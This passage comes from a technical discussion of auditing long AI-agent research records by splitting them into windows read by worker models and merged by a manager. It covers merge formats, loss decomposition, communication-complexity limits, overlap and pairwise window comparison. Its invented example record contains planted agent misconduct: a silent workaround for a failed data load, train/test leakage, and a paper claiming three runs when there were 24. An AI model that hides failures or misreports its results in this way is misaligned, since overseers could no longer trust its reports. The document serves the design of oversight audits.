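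Raising the threshold may not help much, because the scores in the MALT experiment bunched near 0 and 100, with few in between. By the same rule of thumb, an auditor would also need about 150 sound records without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate per record is probably below 2%.

### Merging by a model

A manager model can do more with the workers' reports than count flags. If one worker flags a script that trains on 500 examples, and another quotes a plan for a trial run of that size, the manager can withdraw the flag. It can't do this if the second worker leaves the plan out of its report. Scout also supports this kind of merge. It puts every worker's answer and explanation into one prompt, and the auditor can add instructions, such as to remove duplicates and list the most severe findings first.

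Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, made the form of the reports their main concern. Each worker reads one chunk of a long text with a question in mind and returns four things:

- the facts in the chunk that bear on the question;
- the reasoning from those facts to an answer;
- the answer itself, or "NO INFORMATION" if the chunk has nothing relevant;
- a confidence score out of 5.

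Separate workers might use the confidence scale differently, so the prompt includes an example. Its text says Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim "Jerry can swim" scores 5, "Jerry will become an athlete" scores 3.5 and "Jerry can play chess" scores 0. The manager uses the scores to choose between conflicting answers. If the reports are too long for one call, a "collapse" stage first merges them in batches, and each merged report keeps the same four parts.

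Zhou and colleagues tested the method on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks on texts that average over 100,000 tokens. Llama3-70B, which could read only about 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.66 points with the method, while GPT-4, reading whole texts, averaged 57.34. LongAgent, an earlier splitting method, averaged 53.81 with the same Llama model. LongAgent's manager groups the workers' answers and picks one worker from each group at random, which Zhou and colleagues say loses evidence. All these models are now old, but a test that removed parts of the method is still informative.

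| Version | Retrieval | English texts | Code debugging | Number finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
| Without the shared confidence scale | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
| Without the scale or the structured reports | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

Removing the shared scale lowered scores by a few points. Removing the structured reports as well lowered scores by another 34 points on number finding, which means picking a number, such as the largest, from a long list. It did not lower scores on retrieval, where one chunk holds the whole answer.

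Using the method unchanged for an audit would cause a problem, because the later stages ignore reports marked "NO INFORMATION". In the invented record, window 2 contains an ordinary list of test files. A worker asked for evidence of errors in that window could correctly report none, and the manager would then never receive the list, which it needs to detect error C.

The confidence scores are also a problem because they measure how well the text supports a statement. The paper in window 25 fully supports the false claim that there were only three runs, so a worker would be right to give that claim 5 points. When two reports disagree in question answering, at least one is usually wrong or incomplete, and the manager's job is to pick the better one. In an audit, both reports may be accurate about their own windows, and their disagreement may reflect an error in the record. The manager should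 therefore list contradictions between reports, with the location of each statement, before trying to resolve any.

### Merging in a tree

The collapse stage can also keep related reports apart for too long. If it groups reports in the order of the record, those on windows 2 and 21 may not be combined until the final merge, after another model has shortened both. *ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups text by topic instead. A small model first breaks each chunk into titled sections with keywords and summaries. The software then clusters sections with similar content, and a model writes a parent summary for each cluster. Repeating this produces a tree in which passages from opposite ends of a document can share a parent. The audit, or in the paper the question answering, runs from the bottom up. Workers report on the lowest sections in the same four-part form, a merge combines the reports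 of neighbouring branches, and this repeats at each higher level until one answer remains.

With GPT-4o, the method answered 85 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly on texts that averaged 184,000 tokens. LongAgent answered 72 correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 45 from texts truncated to fit its context window. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 85% to 79% without the upper levels of the tree and to 78% without confidence scores. With 100 questions, differences of six or seven could be partly due to chance.

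However, ToM keeps only the seven chunks that most resemble the question before it builds the tree. It uses 8,000-token chunks for such texts, so it keeps at most 56,000 tokens. This suits a question about a particular character or event, but a general question about errors doesn't resemble any one passage, so an audit would have to build the tree from the whole record.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the merging with an invented museum robbery, which also shows how a merge can lose details unnoticed. In the first passage, the thief knew about a security system that the museum had installed a month earlier. In the second, one suspect is Alex Turner, a security consultant whom the museum fired the previous year. Turner left before the new system arrived, which raises the question of how he knew about it. But the first worker's report omits when the "new" system arrived, and the merge of the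 two reports omits when Turner was fired. The merge then identifies Turner as the likely thief because of his expertise. (The printed example abbreviates some of its lists, so a fuller report might have kept the dates.) In a third passage, the police search Turner's apartment and find blueprints with the new sensors marked, which supports the answer despite the missing dates. An audit may have no such later evidence, and it would need dates like these to detect post-hoc selection.

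### Asking workers for what the merge needs

Better instructions can prevent some of these losses. Xu and colleagues use an extra model, the planner, to write the instructions. The planner receives the original question, along with the information that several workers will each see one chunk, and writes one prompt for the workers and another for the manager. It then receives some of the cases that the system got wrong and revises the prompts once.

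Their clearest example is finding the second smallest number in a long list. Giving each worker that same question can fail. Suppose the list is split into two windows, one containing 3, 41 and 77 and the other containing 5, 8 and 60. The workers report 41 and 8 as the second smallest in their windows. The answer for the whole list is 5, which neither worker reported, so the manager can't find it. The planner instead told every worker to return its two smallest numbers. The manager then receives 3, 41, 5 and 8, and the second smallest is 5.

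This always works if the workers make no mistakes. Only one number in the whole list can be smaller than the second smallest, so the second smallest must be among the two smallest in its own window. In general, the workers need to return their *k* smallest numbers if the question is about the *k*th smallest. With 25 windows and *k* = 2, the manager gets 50 numbers, most of which are useless. Each worker still has to report both of its numbers, because its window alone doesn't show which ones matter.

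On lists of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini found the right number 11% of the time in a single reading and 55% of the time with windows of 4,000 tokens. The larger GPT-4o reached 33% in a single reading. When the list was only 4,000 tokens long, GPT-4o mini was still right only 64% of the time, so many of the remaining mistakes probably come from the model's difficulty with the task itself. Xu and colleagues compared the planner's prompts with plain ones on this task and on multiple-choice questions. The planner's prompts did visibly better on both in the paper's graphs, but the paper gives no exact figures.

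A planner can write bad instructions too. One of the multiple-choice questions was about how people are most likely to dress for a graduation. The planner instructed each worker to concentrate on one of the four answer options, without specifying which. A worker that followed this could leave out evidence for the other three. The manager's prompt called for an overview of popular trends but didn't include an instruction to choose an answer. Anyone who uses a planner in an audit should read its prompts before sending them to the workers.

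In an audit, the equivalent of returning two numbers is reporting certain facts whether or not they look suspicious. Each worker would list every training run in its window, with its start time, code version, random seed and score, so the manager could count the runs behind error D. It would also report how many examples each script was meant to use and how many it loaded, along with any list of data files and where that list appears.

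This makes the reports longer, and some facts won't fit. The test list in error C has 2,000 entries, and copying them out could take nearly as many tokens as the window. The worker can only report that the list exists and where to find it. Unlike in the example of the two smallest numbers, there is also no proof that a given set of facts will be enough. The designer has to anticipate the possible errors and work out which facts would expose each one.

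## Errors that no single window shows

A designer has to know what an auditor would compare to see an error before working out which facts would expose it. Some errors are visible in a single passage. Others require two passages, which may be adjacent or hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, and a few require every passage of a certain kind in the record.

| What the auditor compares | Typical research errors | In the invented record |
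|---|---|---|
| One place | A mistake in the formula for a metric; a script that trains on the test file | Error A |
| Two near places | A failed step and the silent workaround after it; a warning and the result it undermines | Error B |
| Two distant places | Training and test lists that overlap; a plan that names one metric and a paper that reports another | Error C |
| A count over the whole record | The best of many tries presented as the only one; failed repeats missing from an average | Error D |

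Two places are "near" if they would normally fit in one window, so whether they count as near or distant depends on the window size. A window large enough to hold both lists in error C would bring back the problem of long inputs.

The same fault can belong in different rows. An auditor can see data leakage in one place if a script loads the test file for training, but has to compare two distant places if the agent built the training and test lists separately and they happen to overlap. Some faults fit no row. An agent that chose an easy benchmark may have left a consistent record, so to catch the fault, the auditor would have to know which harder benchmarks were available.

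Zhou and colleagues also distinguish dependencies, where pieces of evidence in several windows rely on each other, from conflicts, where the pieces contradict each other. Error D is a conflict, because the other runs contradict the paper's claim that there were none. Errors B and C are dependencies. A failed load does not contradict a small training set, and two lists of files do not contradict each other, so a manager that checks only for contradictions will miss both errors.

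### Where errors B, C and D disappear

Suppose the workers check their windows independently and write reports of 300 tokens, so most of what they read has to go.

Error B is lost when the workers write their reports, because neither the failed load nor the 500-example training set looks suspicious on its own. If each worker independently has a 20% chance of mentioning its half of the evidence, the manager receives both halves only 4% of the time. Even then, the manager has to guess that the failed load caused the small training set.

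Error C is lost in the same step because the reports have room to mention both lists, but not the names on them. The worker on window 2 couldn't report only the 40 shared names, since nothing in its window distinguishes them from the other 1,960.

An audit can miss error D in either the map step or the merge. If the workers report only what looks suspicious, they will leave out the runs, because each run is ordinary on its own. If they do report the runs, the manager may still miscount them, since a run that spans two chunks appears in two reports, and so does a run whose results the agent reread later.

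But the manager needs only four of the 24 runs to refute the paper's claim that there were three, as long as the four are clearly different and clearly belong to the same experiment. If each run has a 20% chance of being reported to the manager with its start time or some other identifying mark, the manager will learn of at least four about 74% of the time. At the same rate, the manager would receive both halves of error B only 4% of the time. The manager can therefore catch an error that leaves many traces from careless reports much more often than one that depends on two particular facts.

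In all three cases, the worker judges a detail's importance from its own window, but that importance depends on another window. A failed load followed by a proper retry is unimportant on its own, so even a careful worker would leave it out of the summary. The worker can't tell which harmless details will matter later, so it drops them along with hundreds of others.

Longer reports only partly solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues warn that overly simple reports lose details that later stages need, while overly detailed ones take more compute and can distract the model that merges them. If the record contains 40 failed loads and the workers report them all, the manager has 40 leads, of which perhaps one is worth following.

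### Splitting the loss into three parts

These failures call for different repairs, so it helps to know how much each contributes. The framework that Xu and colleagues propose does this by comparing four scores on the same task:

- *S*₀ is the score of the correct answer.
- *S*₁ is the score of the best possible manager when it works from ideal window reports.
- *S*₂ is the score of the actual manager when it works from the same ideal reports.
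- *S*₃ is the score of the actual manager when it works from the reports that the workers really wrote.

The system's fidelity is the share of the ideal score that it keeps:

*S*₃/*S*₀ = (*S*₁/*S*₀) × (*S*₂/*S*₁) × (*S*₃/*S*₂)

The ratio *S*₁/*S*₀ is the task fidelity, which falls when even ideal reports can't hold the information the answer requires, for example because the format is too short. *S*₂/*S*₁ is the aggregator fidelity, which falls when the manager merges good reports badly. *S*₃/*S*₂ is the model fidelity, which falls when the workers make mistakes in their own windows. The equation is true by algebra because the intermediate scores cancel.

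Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum of losses:

total loss = task loss + aggregator loss + model loss

Suppose the three fidelities are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.75. The system keeps 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54 of the ideal score. In natural logarithms, the losses are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.29, which add up to 0.62, or −ln 0.54. Adding the shortfalls gives nearly the right answer when every fidelity is close to 1, but here it gives 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.55, while the real shortfall is 0.46.

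In these terms, error B is mainly a model loss, since a better report could have included the failed load. Error D is partly an aggregator loss if the reports identify the runs and the manager still fails to count them. Error C should be a task loss, but that depends on the meaning of "ideal reports". Xu and colleagues define them as the best reports that fit a fixed format. With hindsight, the best report on window 2 would list the 40 shared names and nothing else. By that standard the task loss is almost zero, and the error is attributed to the workers, who could only have guessed which names to list. For an audit, the ideal report has to be the best one that a worker could write from its own window and instructions.

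A smaller difficulty is that an audit that misses its one planted error scores zero, which has no logarithm. The score should therefore be an average, such as recall over many records with planted errors. This test can also partly separate the terms. The tester knows which facts reveal each planted error, so they can write good reports by hand and give them to the manager. If recall stays low, the problem is in the manager or the report format, but if it rises sharply, the workers had been leaving out facts that would have fitted. In the experiments on long texts, the terms were instead inferred from how scores changed with window size and how far the results from split texts differed from those of a single reading.

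The framework describes three situations, two of them with colourful names:

- In the trivial case, all the losses are close to zero. Looking up one fact that stands in one place is an example.
- In the "Silo Effect", the task loss dominates. The answer needs connections across the text that the reports don't preserve, and a better model won't fix this.
- In the "Brain Fog", the model loss dominates. The text is so long that a single reading fails, and splitting helps most.

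### When splitting should win

Xu and colleagues also give a proposition about very long texts. It compares one strong model that reads everything with a group of weaker models that read fixed-size windows, and it makes two assumptions:

1. The strong model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length *T*, so that loss/*T* increases without limit.
2. Each window adds at most a fixed amount of loss to the split system, including the overhead of splitting and merging.

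The number of windows is proportional to *T*, so the split system's loss grows at most in proportion to *T*. The strong model's loss eventually overtakes it. Beyond some length *T*₀, then, splitting must always give a lower loss.

The published scores allow a rough test of the first assumption. The next table converts accuracy into loss for models that read the whole text in one call. If loss grew in proportion to length, it would double between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

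| Task and model | Accuracy at 64K | Accuracy at 128K | Growth in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number finding, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.8 times |
| Number finding, GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
| Number finding, Llama-70B | 0.39 | 0.09 | 2.6 times |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | No loss |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.60 | 3.4 times |
| Retrieval, Llama-70B | 0.91 | 0.15 | 20 times |

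The assumption fits the two weaker models over this last doubling in length. It doesn't fit GPT-4o, which made no retrieval errors at any length and whose loss on number finding slightly less than doubled. Between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the loss on number finding grew by less than 50% for all three models. GPT-4o looks worse if one counts only the loss beyond what it had at 1,000 tokens, which more than tripled in the last doubling. But one doubling can't establish what happens as length grows indefinitely. The longest texts also filled the models' context windows, so some of the sudden drop may have come from working at the maximum length.

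On some tasks the assumption can't hold at every length. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, however long the text. Its average loss can't rise much above 1.39, the loss at that accuracy, unless it does worse than guessing. A similar limit applies to an audit that returns only "faulty" or "sound", but not to one that must locate the error, because a blind guess at the location would almost never be right.

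The second assumption rules out much of what makes an audit difficult. It requires a finite task loss, so the reports must preserve at least some of the answer. If a report format can never carry the evidence for error C, the task fidelity for that error is zero and the loss is infinite. The manager's input also grows with the record. At the report length in the invented example, a record of about 7 million tokens would give the manager 128,000 tokens of reports, a length at which GPT-4o did badly on number finding. The proposition allows a hierarchy of managers if the hierarchy's error stays under control.

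Even where both assumptions hold, splitting may beat a single reading and still score poorly. When the loss grows in proportion to length, the score shrinks exponentially. If each window adds a loss of 0.02, a record of 25 windows keeps 61% of the ideal score, and a record of 100 windows keeps 14%, which would still beat a single reading that kept 10%.

### What happened on texts of 128,000 tokens

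The main experiments tested how these losses affect performance on six tasks, none of which was an audit of research. In the retrieval task, the model had to find the value paired with a given key in a long list of random pairs. The others were finding a number, answering two sets of questions about English prose, writing summaries, and identifying a masked speaker.

When GPT-4o read the whole list at once, its accuracy on number finding fell from 0.67 at 1,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000. The table compares reading all 128,000 tokens at once with splitting them into windows of 16,000, for the two models that Xu and colleagues tested both ways on every task.

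| Task | Llama-70B, whole | Llama-70B, split | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Number finding | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Open questions | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Questions with four options | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Summaries | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Masked speaker | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

On number finding, Llama-70B scored 0.57 with windows of 16,000 tokens, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 reading the whole input at once. On identifying the masked speaker, splitting the input cut Llama-70B's score by more than half. GPT-4o mini's score fell less, and both models did poorly on this task even without splitting. Llama-70B's two scores on four-option questions are close to chance, so that row shows little about splitting. With windows of 4,000 tokens, the model scored 0.46 on those questions.

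The framework classes retrieval as trivial because window size makes little difference once the text is split. But splitting the text raised Llama-70B's score from 0.15 to 1.00, the largest gain in the table. A task that is trivial for a model with a short window can be very hard for the same model with a long one, so each of the three situations describes a combination of task, model and length.

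The contrast between number finding and the masked speaker is more useful for an audit. Both tasks involve the whole text, but in number finding a worker can pass on a few numbers that are certain to include what the manager needs, as the planner's prompts showed. No such short summary exists for the dialogue, where a remark in one scene may identify a speaker only in light of another scene. The hard part is therefore finding a short report that preserves the answer, and for some questions about an entire record, none exists. Errors B and C are more like the dialogue, but counting runs is fairly easy if every run has an identifier, because the manager can remove duplicates from a combined list.

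Simple remedies did little to help identify the masked speaker. Llama's score stayed at 0.07 when neighbouring windows shared 1,000 tokens. Giving it only the passages retrieved by a search lowered its score from 0.18 to 0.10 with keyword search and to 0.14 with search by meaning. Searching requires knowing what to look for, which is also a problem for an auditor who doesn't yet suspect an error.

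All these models date from 2024, but later experiments address parts of the same problem. Guo and colleagues also gave their 100 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It answered 57 correctly from the whole text, 76 with LongAgent's splitting and 80 with their own tree method. These results agree with the earlier gains, but the whole-text condition cut off anything beyond the model's context window, which could explain part of the difference.

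Their shorter texts avoid that problem. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, GPT-4o scored 55.2 from whole texts of about 9,100 tokens and 55.3 with LongAgent. On two similar sets, splitting raised its score by about 5 and 10 points. The large drop for split reading in *ChunkRank* also came from HotpotQA, but in a test with no manager to merge the answers. The models, text lengths and window sizes also differed, but the comparison suggests that some of the drop in such tests comes from poor merging. The question in these tests also tells each worker what to look for, whereas the worker on window 12 has no question about that data file.

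### What a short report can carry

Communication complexity, a field of computer science, formalizes the worker's difficulty. It studies how many bits (zeros and ones) two parties must exchange to answer a question when each sees only half of the input. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, describes a problem called INDEX that matches the case of the harmless detail. One party holds a string of *n* bits and sends a single message to the other, who knows which position matters and must name the bit there. In an audit, the sender is a worker, and the receiver is a manager who has learned from another window which detail to ask about.

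The message has to grow in proportion to *n*, even if the receiver may sometimes be wrong. The proof uses a random string and a random position. Each message determines the receiver's answer for every position, so it amounts to one guess at the whole string. A message of 0.1*n* bits allows only 2^(0.1*n*) different guesses, but there are 2^*n* possible strings. For large *n*, at least half of all strings differ from every guess in at least a quarter of their positions. The receiver is therefore wrong at least ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the time.

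Real records and their important details are not random, so instructions to report seeds, scores and dataset sizes can work. The result applies to details that nobody anticipated. It also assumes that the message goes only one way. If the receiver can first send the position it needs, doing so takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 19 bits for any token in a record of 400,000 tokens.

Other questions need far less communication. To test whether two files are identical without any chance of error, one party must in the worst case send as many bits as the file contains. With shared random choices, a few bits are enough. Roughgarden credits this result to Yao in 1979 and proves it as follows:

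1. Both parties use the same random rule to select some positions in their files.
2. Each party works out whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even.
3. They compare the two results, which takes one bit.

The results always match for identical files and differ with probability exactly ½ for files that differ anywhere. After forty independent rounds, the chance that different files pass as identical is less than one in a trillion, whatever their size. In practice, a fixed hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, serves the same purpose. An auditor's software can add a file's hash to every report that mentions the file, so the manager can tell whether the data file in window 3 is still the same in window 20.

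Comparing hashes doesn't help with error C, because the training and test lists are supposed to differ, so their hashes will differ whether or not any names leaked. Checking whether two lists share an entry, a problem computer scientists call set disjointness, requires much more communication. Suppose the possible entries are *n* known files and the worker on the test list sends fewer than *n* bits. There are 2^*n* possible lists but fewer possible messages, so two different lists must produce the same message. Some file is on one of these lists and missing from the other. If the training list contains only that file, the manager gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one.

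This simple argument covers reports that must always lead to the right answer. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that communication must still grow in proportion to *n* in the worst case if the parties use randomness and exchange any number of messages. Razborov simplified the proof the same year. According to *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014), the bound holds even when the two lists share at most one entry, so the problem is hard even if no more than one test file has leaked.

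When the lists are short compared with the number of possible entries, the parties can use a method by Håstad and Wigderson that needs a number of bits proportional to the list length *k*. Sağlam and Tardos (2013) describe it in *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems*. The parties take turns naming a random set that contains everything on their own list, and the other party discards any of its entries that fall outside that set. If the lists have nothing in common, each turn removes about half of the entries, so the lists are soon empty. The method is mainly of theoretical interest because it requires an exponential amount of randomness, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) points out.

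Workers that report only once can't take turns. For short lists of *k* entries, *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012) proves that a single message must grow in proportion to *k* log *k*. Sending a short hash of each entry achieves this rate. A manager who has seen neither list can do no better than a receiver who holds one.

These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give a minimum report length for error C. In practice, if the training list also has 2,000 entries, 32-bit hashes keep the chance of any false match below one in 1,000. At eight characters each, the hashes for one list take up 16,000 characters, or at least 4,000 tokens, which is 13 times the length of an ordinary report in the invented audit.

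Error C, where 40 entries leaked, is easier to catch by sampling than the worst case, a single leaked file. Software could apply the same hash function to both lists and report only the names whose hashes fall in a fixed twentieth of the range. About 100 of the 2,000 test names would remain, and any shared name kept from one list would also be kept from the other. The chance of keeping at least one of the 40 shared names is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If each list were sampled with its own random twentieth, only 0.1 shared names would appear in both samples on average. The shared hash rule would catch a single leaked file only 5% of the time.

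An audit can still find error C, because the theorems describe parties that can't see each other's text, whereas in an audit one computer usually stores the whole record. Once the two lists are in a structured form, a program can compare them directly. A manager that can reread the source could also request windows 2 and 21 together, which would give it up to 32,000 tokens to read. That amount is consistent with the bound and still practical, but the manager would first need a reason to request those two windows.

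## Overlapping windows and comparing windows in pairs

An auditor can also show one worker separated facts without suspecting anything in advance. Neighbouring windows can share some text, which takes little extra compute but helps only with facts that are close together. Alternatively, one worker can receive two or more windows in the same call, which works at any distance but takes far more compute.

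### What overlap can recover

Suppose every window is *w* tokens long and starts *s* tokens after the one before it, so neighbours share *w* − *s* tokens. Two facts span *d* tokens, from the start of the first to the end of the second. A window holds both if it starts at or before the first fact, but no more than *w* − *d* tokens before it. Since a new window starts every *s* tokens, the share of positions at which some window holds both facts is

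*P* = min(1, (*w* − *d*)/*s*)

for *d* below *w*. Facts that span no more than the overlap always appear together in some window, and facts that span *w* tokens or more never do. Workers read each token about *w*/*s* times on average, so the reading cost rises by the same factor.

With windows of 16,000 tokens and an overlap of 1,000, the stride is 15,000. Covering the invented record then takes 27 windows instead of 25, and the workers read 426,000 tokens, about 7% more. Window 13 now runs from token 180,000 to 196,000 and contains both halves of error B, the failed load and the silent workaround, though the worker still has to recognise the connection. The overlap doesn't help with errors C and D, because their facts are much too far apart.

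The next table applies the formula to 16,000-token windows.

| Distance between the facts | No overlap | 1,000 shared | 8,000 shared | 12,000 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 88% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 25% | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| 16,000 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens read | 400,000 | 426,000 | 784,000 | 1,552,000 |

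A small overlap barely helps with facts that are further apart than the overlap. A large overlap adds a lot of reading mainly when the windows are short. An overlap of 8,000 tokens nearly doubles the reading with windows of 16,000 tokens, but adds only about 14% with windows of 64,000.

Some security tools overlap their windows by at least half, despite the extra processing. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026), which looks for attacks in network traffic, starts a new window every half window because separate windows can split a change in behaviour and weaken the signal. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) describes a detector for vulnerable functions whose windows also start at most half a window apart. The detector repeats the function's signature at the top of every window, and an audit could repeat the current run's planned settings in the same way. In error B, the worker that sees the 500-example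 training set could then notice that the plan called for more. A 300-token header would add about 8,000 tokens over 27 windows, but it would help only with facts that someone chose to include.

### Tests of overlap

On four of their 128,000-token tasks, Xu and colleagues ran Llama-70B with and without 1,000 shared tokens between neighbouring windows.

| Task | 16K windows, no overlap | 16K windows, 1K overlap | 4K windows, no overlap | 4K windows, 1K overlap |
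|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Open questions | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Masked speaker | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most scores barely changed. The largest change was on open questions, where the split system's score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 that the same model scored in a single call.

Xu and colleagues suggest that extensive overlap could burden the manager with redundant or conflicting reports, but they didn't test whether this caused the fall. The fall could also be chance. The 0.63 was the best result from seven window sizes, with 0.56 at 8,000 tokens and 0.54 at 32,000, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. The overlap may also have moved the cuts and separated facts that had shared a window. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the runs,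 trying shifted cuts without overlap, and removing duplicate findings before the merge.

The overlap also had little to recover. Without it, windows of 16,000 tokens separate two facts 1,000 tokens apart only 6% of the time. Windows of 4,000 tokens separate them 25% of the time, so the lack of any gain there is more informative. But nobody knows how many of the questions depended on two facts that close together.

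Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlap either. They split Wikipedia articles into passages of 50 to 500 tokens, used a search program to pick the most relevant ones, and gave those to a small model, Ministral-8B, to answer factual questions. An overlap of 10 to 20% changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.001 and mostly added near-duplicates to the search results. They recommend no overlap unless there is evidence that it helps. Splitting a passage does less harm in their setup than in an audit, because the search can return both halves to the same model, whereas an audit worker receives only its own window.

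Neither test measured recall on errors like B. For an audit, guaranteeing that no cut separates facts within 1,000 tokens of each other is worth 7% more reading. Cutting at safe points can keep a failed step with its workaround without extra reading, but only if the software detects the failure. Overlap doesn't depend on detecting failures, so it makes sense to use both.

### The same passage in two reports

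Overlap produces duplicate findings, and some merging rules handle them badly. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) shows an extreme case with security logs. Its windows hold five or ten log entries and move forward one entry at a time, so a single malicious entry can make ten windows in a row count as malicious. In an audit with a half-window overlap, nearly every passage appears in two windows, so one harmless oddity could be flagged twice and satisfy a rule that requires two flagged windows. Duplicates also make the run count for error D less reliable.

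Software can remove most duplicates if every finding cites its place in the whole record, but it shouldn't discard a report just because another one covers the same lines. One worker may see the failed load at the end of its window and call it harmless, while the next sees both the failure and the workaround and flags both. A merge that keeps only the first report of each passage would lose the second worker's finding, which was based on more evidence. *HSMLog* (2026), a detector for the logs of devices that store cryptographic keys, applies a strict version of this principle in training by labeling a window anomalous only if it contains a whole incident. A manager could similarly give more weight to the worker that saw more of the text around a disputed passage, which requires each report to state where its window begins and ends.

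### Comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of windows puts the lists of error C in the same call, which overlapping windows could do only if the overlap covered most of the record. With *n* windows there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each window is read *n* − 1 times. For the invented record, this takes 300 calls of 32,000 tokens each, or 9.6 million tokens, 24 times a single reading. Doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. A trace of 2.5 million tokens, the length of the one in *AutoSFT*, would need 12,246 calls and about 390 million tokens.

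One of the 300 calls contains windows 2 and 21, so one worker has both lists. It still has to find 40 shared names among thousands. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models asked to find a contradiction within a single document had accuracies between 0.006 and 0.456, depending on the model and prompt. They did better when the conflicting statements were in separate documents. Presenting the two windows as two labelled documents may therefore help, although the two kinds of contradiction may also have differed in difficulty.

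Comparing windows in pairs also produces more false alarms. If each call has an independent 2% chance of a false flag, an audit of 300 pairs will flag 99.8% of sound records, compared with 40% for an audit of 25 single windows.

Even this comparison misses error D. No window holds more than two runs, so a worker that sees the paper and one other window finds at most two, which is consistent with the paper's report of three. A worker that sees two windows without the paper may find four runs, but it can't check that count against the paper.

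Finding error D requires a count, which takes much less work. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (2012) defines the replication rate as the average number of places to which a program must send each piece of input. For counting words, the rate is 1, however small the pieces are. An auditor can likewise count identified runs in a single reading.

Many tasks that seem to need pairwise reading don't need it either. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) shows this for questions about long lists, where a model can often classify each entry once and leave the rest to calculation. Error C can be handled similarly, since a program can compare the two lists. Pairwise reading is more useful when a model must understand two passages to judge how they relate, for example to decide whether a code change invalidates an earlier result.

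### Putting several windows in one call

Two windows can meet in a call that also contains others, so covering every pair takes far fewer than 300 calls. Afrati, Dolev and colleagues (2015), in *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce*, describe an efficient arrangement for *q*² equal inputs when each call holds *q* of them and *q* is a prime number. For 25 windows and *q* = 5, it works as follows:

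1. Place the windows in a 5 × 5 grid, with windows 1 to 5 in the top row, and number the rows and columns from 0 to 4.
2. Make one call for each column.
3. For each value of *t* from 0 to 4, make five more calls, and put the window in row *i* and column *j* into the call numbered (*i* + *tj*) mod 5, the remainder after dividing by 5.

Every pair of windows appears together in exactly one of the 30 calls. For example, window 2 is in row 0 and column 1, and window 21 is in row 4 and column 0. They appear together when *t* = 4, in a call that also contains windows 8, 14 and 20. Each call is 80,000 tokens long, so the workers read 2.4 million tokens in total, six times the length of the record. Afrati and colleagues prove that no other arrangement with five windows per call can cover every pair with less reading.

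This arrangement can even reveal error D. The paper's window appears in six calls, each with four other windows, and together these calls cover the rest of the record. Since there are 24 runs, at least one of the six calls must include four or more runs along with the paper. The worker on that call could refute the claim that there were only three runs, though it wouldn't learn the full number.

But longer calls make counting harder. In *Oolong* (2025), a test of combining facts from across a text, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 87.6 at 16,000 tokens to 70.6 at 64,000, and GPT-5's fell from 84.5 to 61.2. Newer models' scores may fall less, but an auditor would have to check this at 80,000 tokens before relying on the arrangement.

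Larger batches don't always reduce accuracy when the texts are short. In *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, Trummer (2025) asked GPT-4 to find contradictions between 10 invented statements and 100 invented emails, each about 15 tokens long. Checking one pair per call took 435 seconds, while checking them in batches took three seconds and nearly doubled the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Only about ten of the 1,000 pairs were real contradictions, so a few correct answers could account for much of the gain. In two other tasks, batching slightly lowered the score. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) describes a database system that reads three sample rows from each table before choosing a batch size, because very large batches save money but cause mistakes.

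### Choosing which pairs to compare

An auditor can also compare only the pairs that seem likely to matter. The simplest choice is to compare the paper with every other window, which takes 24 calls and 768,000 tokens in the invented record. This would help find errors such as a paper reporting a different metric from the one named in the plan. It would miss error C, because neither list is in the paper.

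A more general rule is to pair windows that share a file name, variable or run identifier, ignoring those that appear in almost every window. Software lists these names and selects the pairs. If it selected 30 pairs, the workers would read 960,000 tokens, a tenth of what they would read to compare every pair. The rule would select windows 2 and 21 because they share 40 file names, and a report listing those names would almost be enough to reveal the error.

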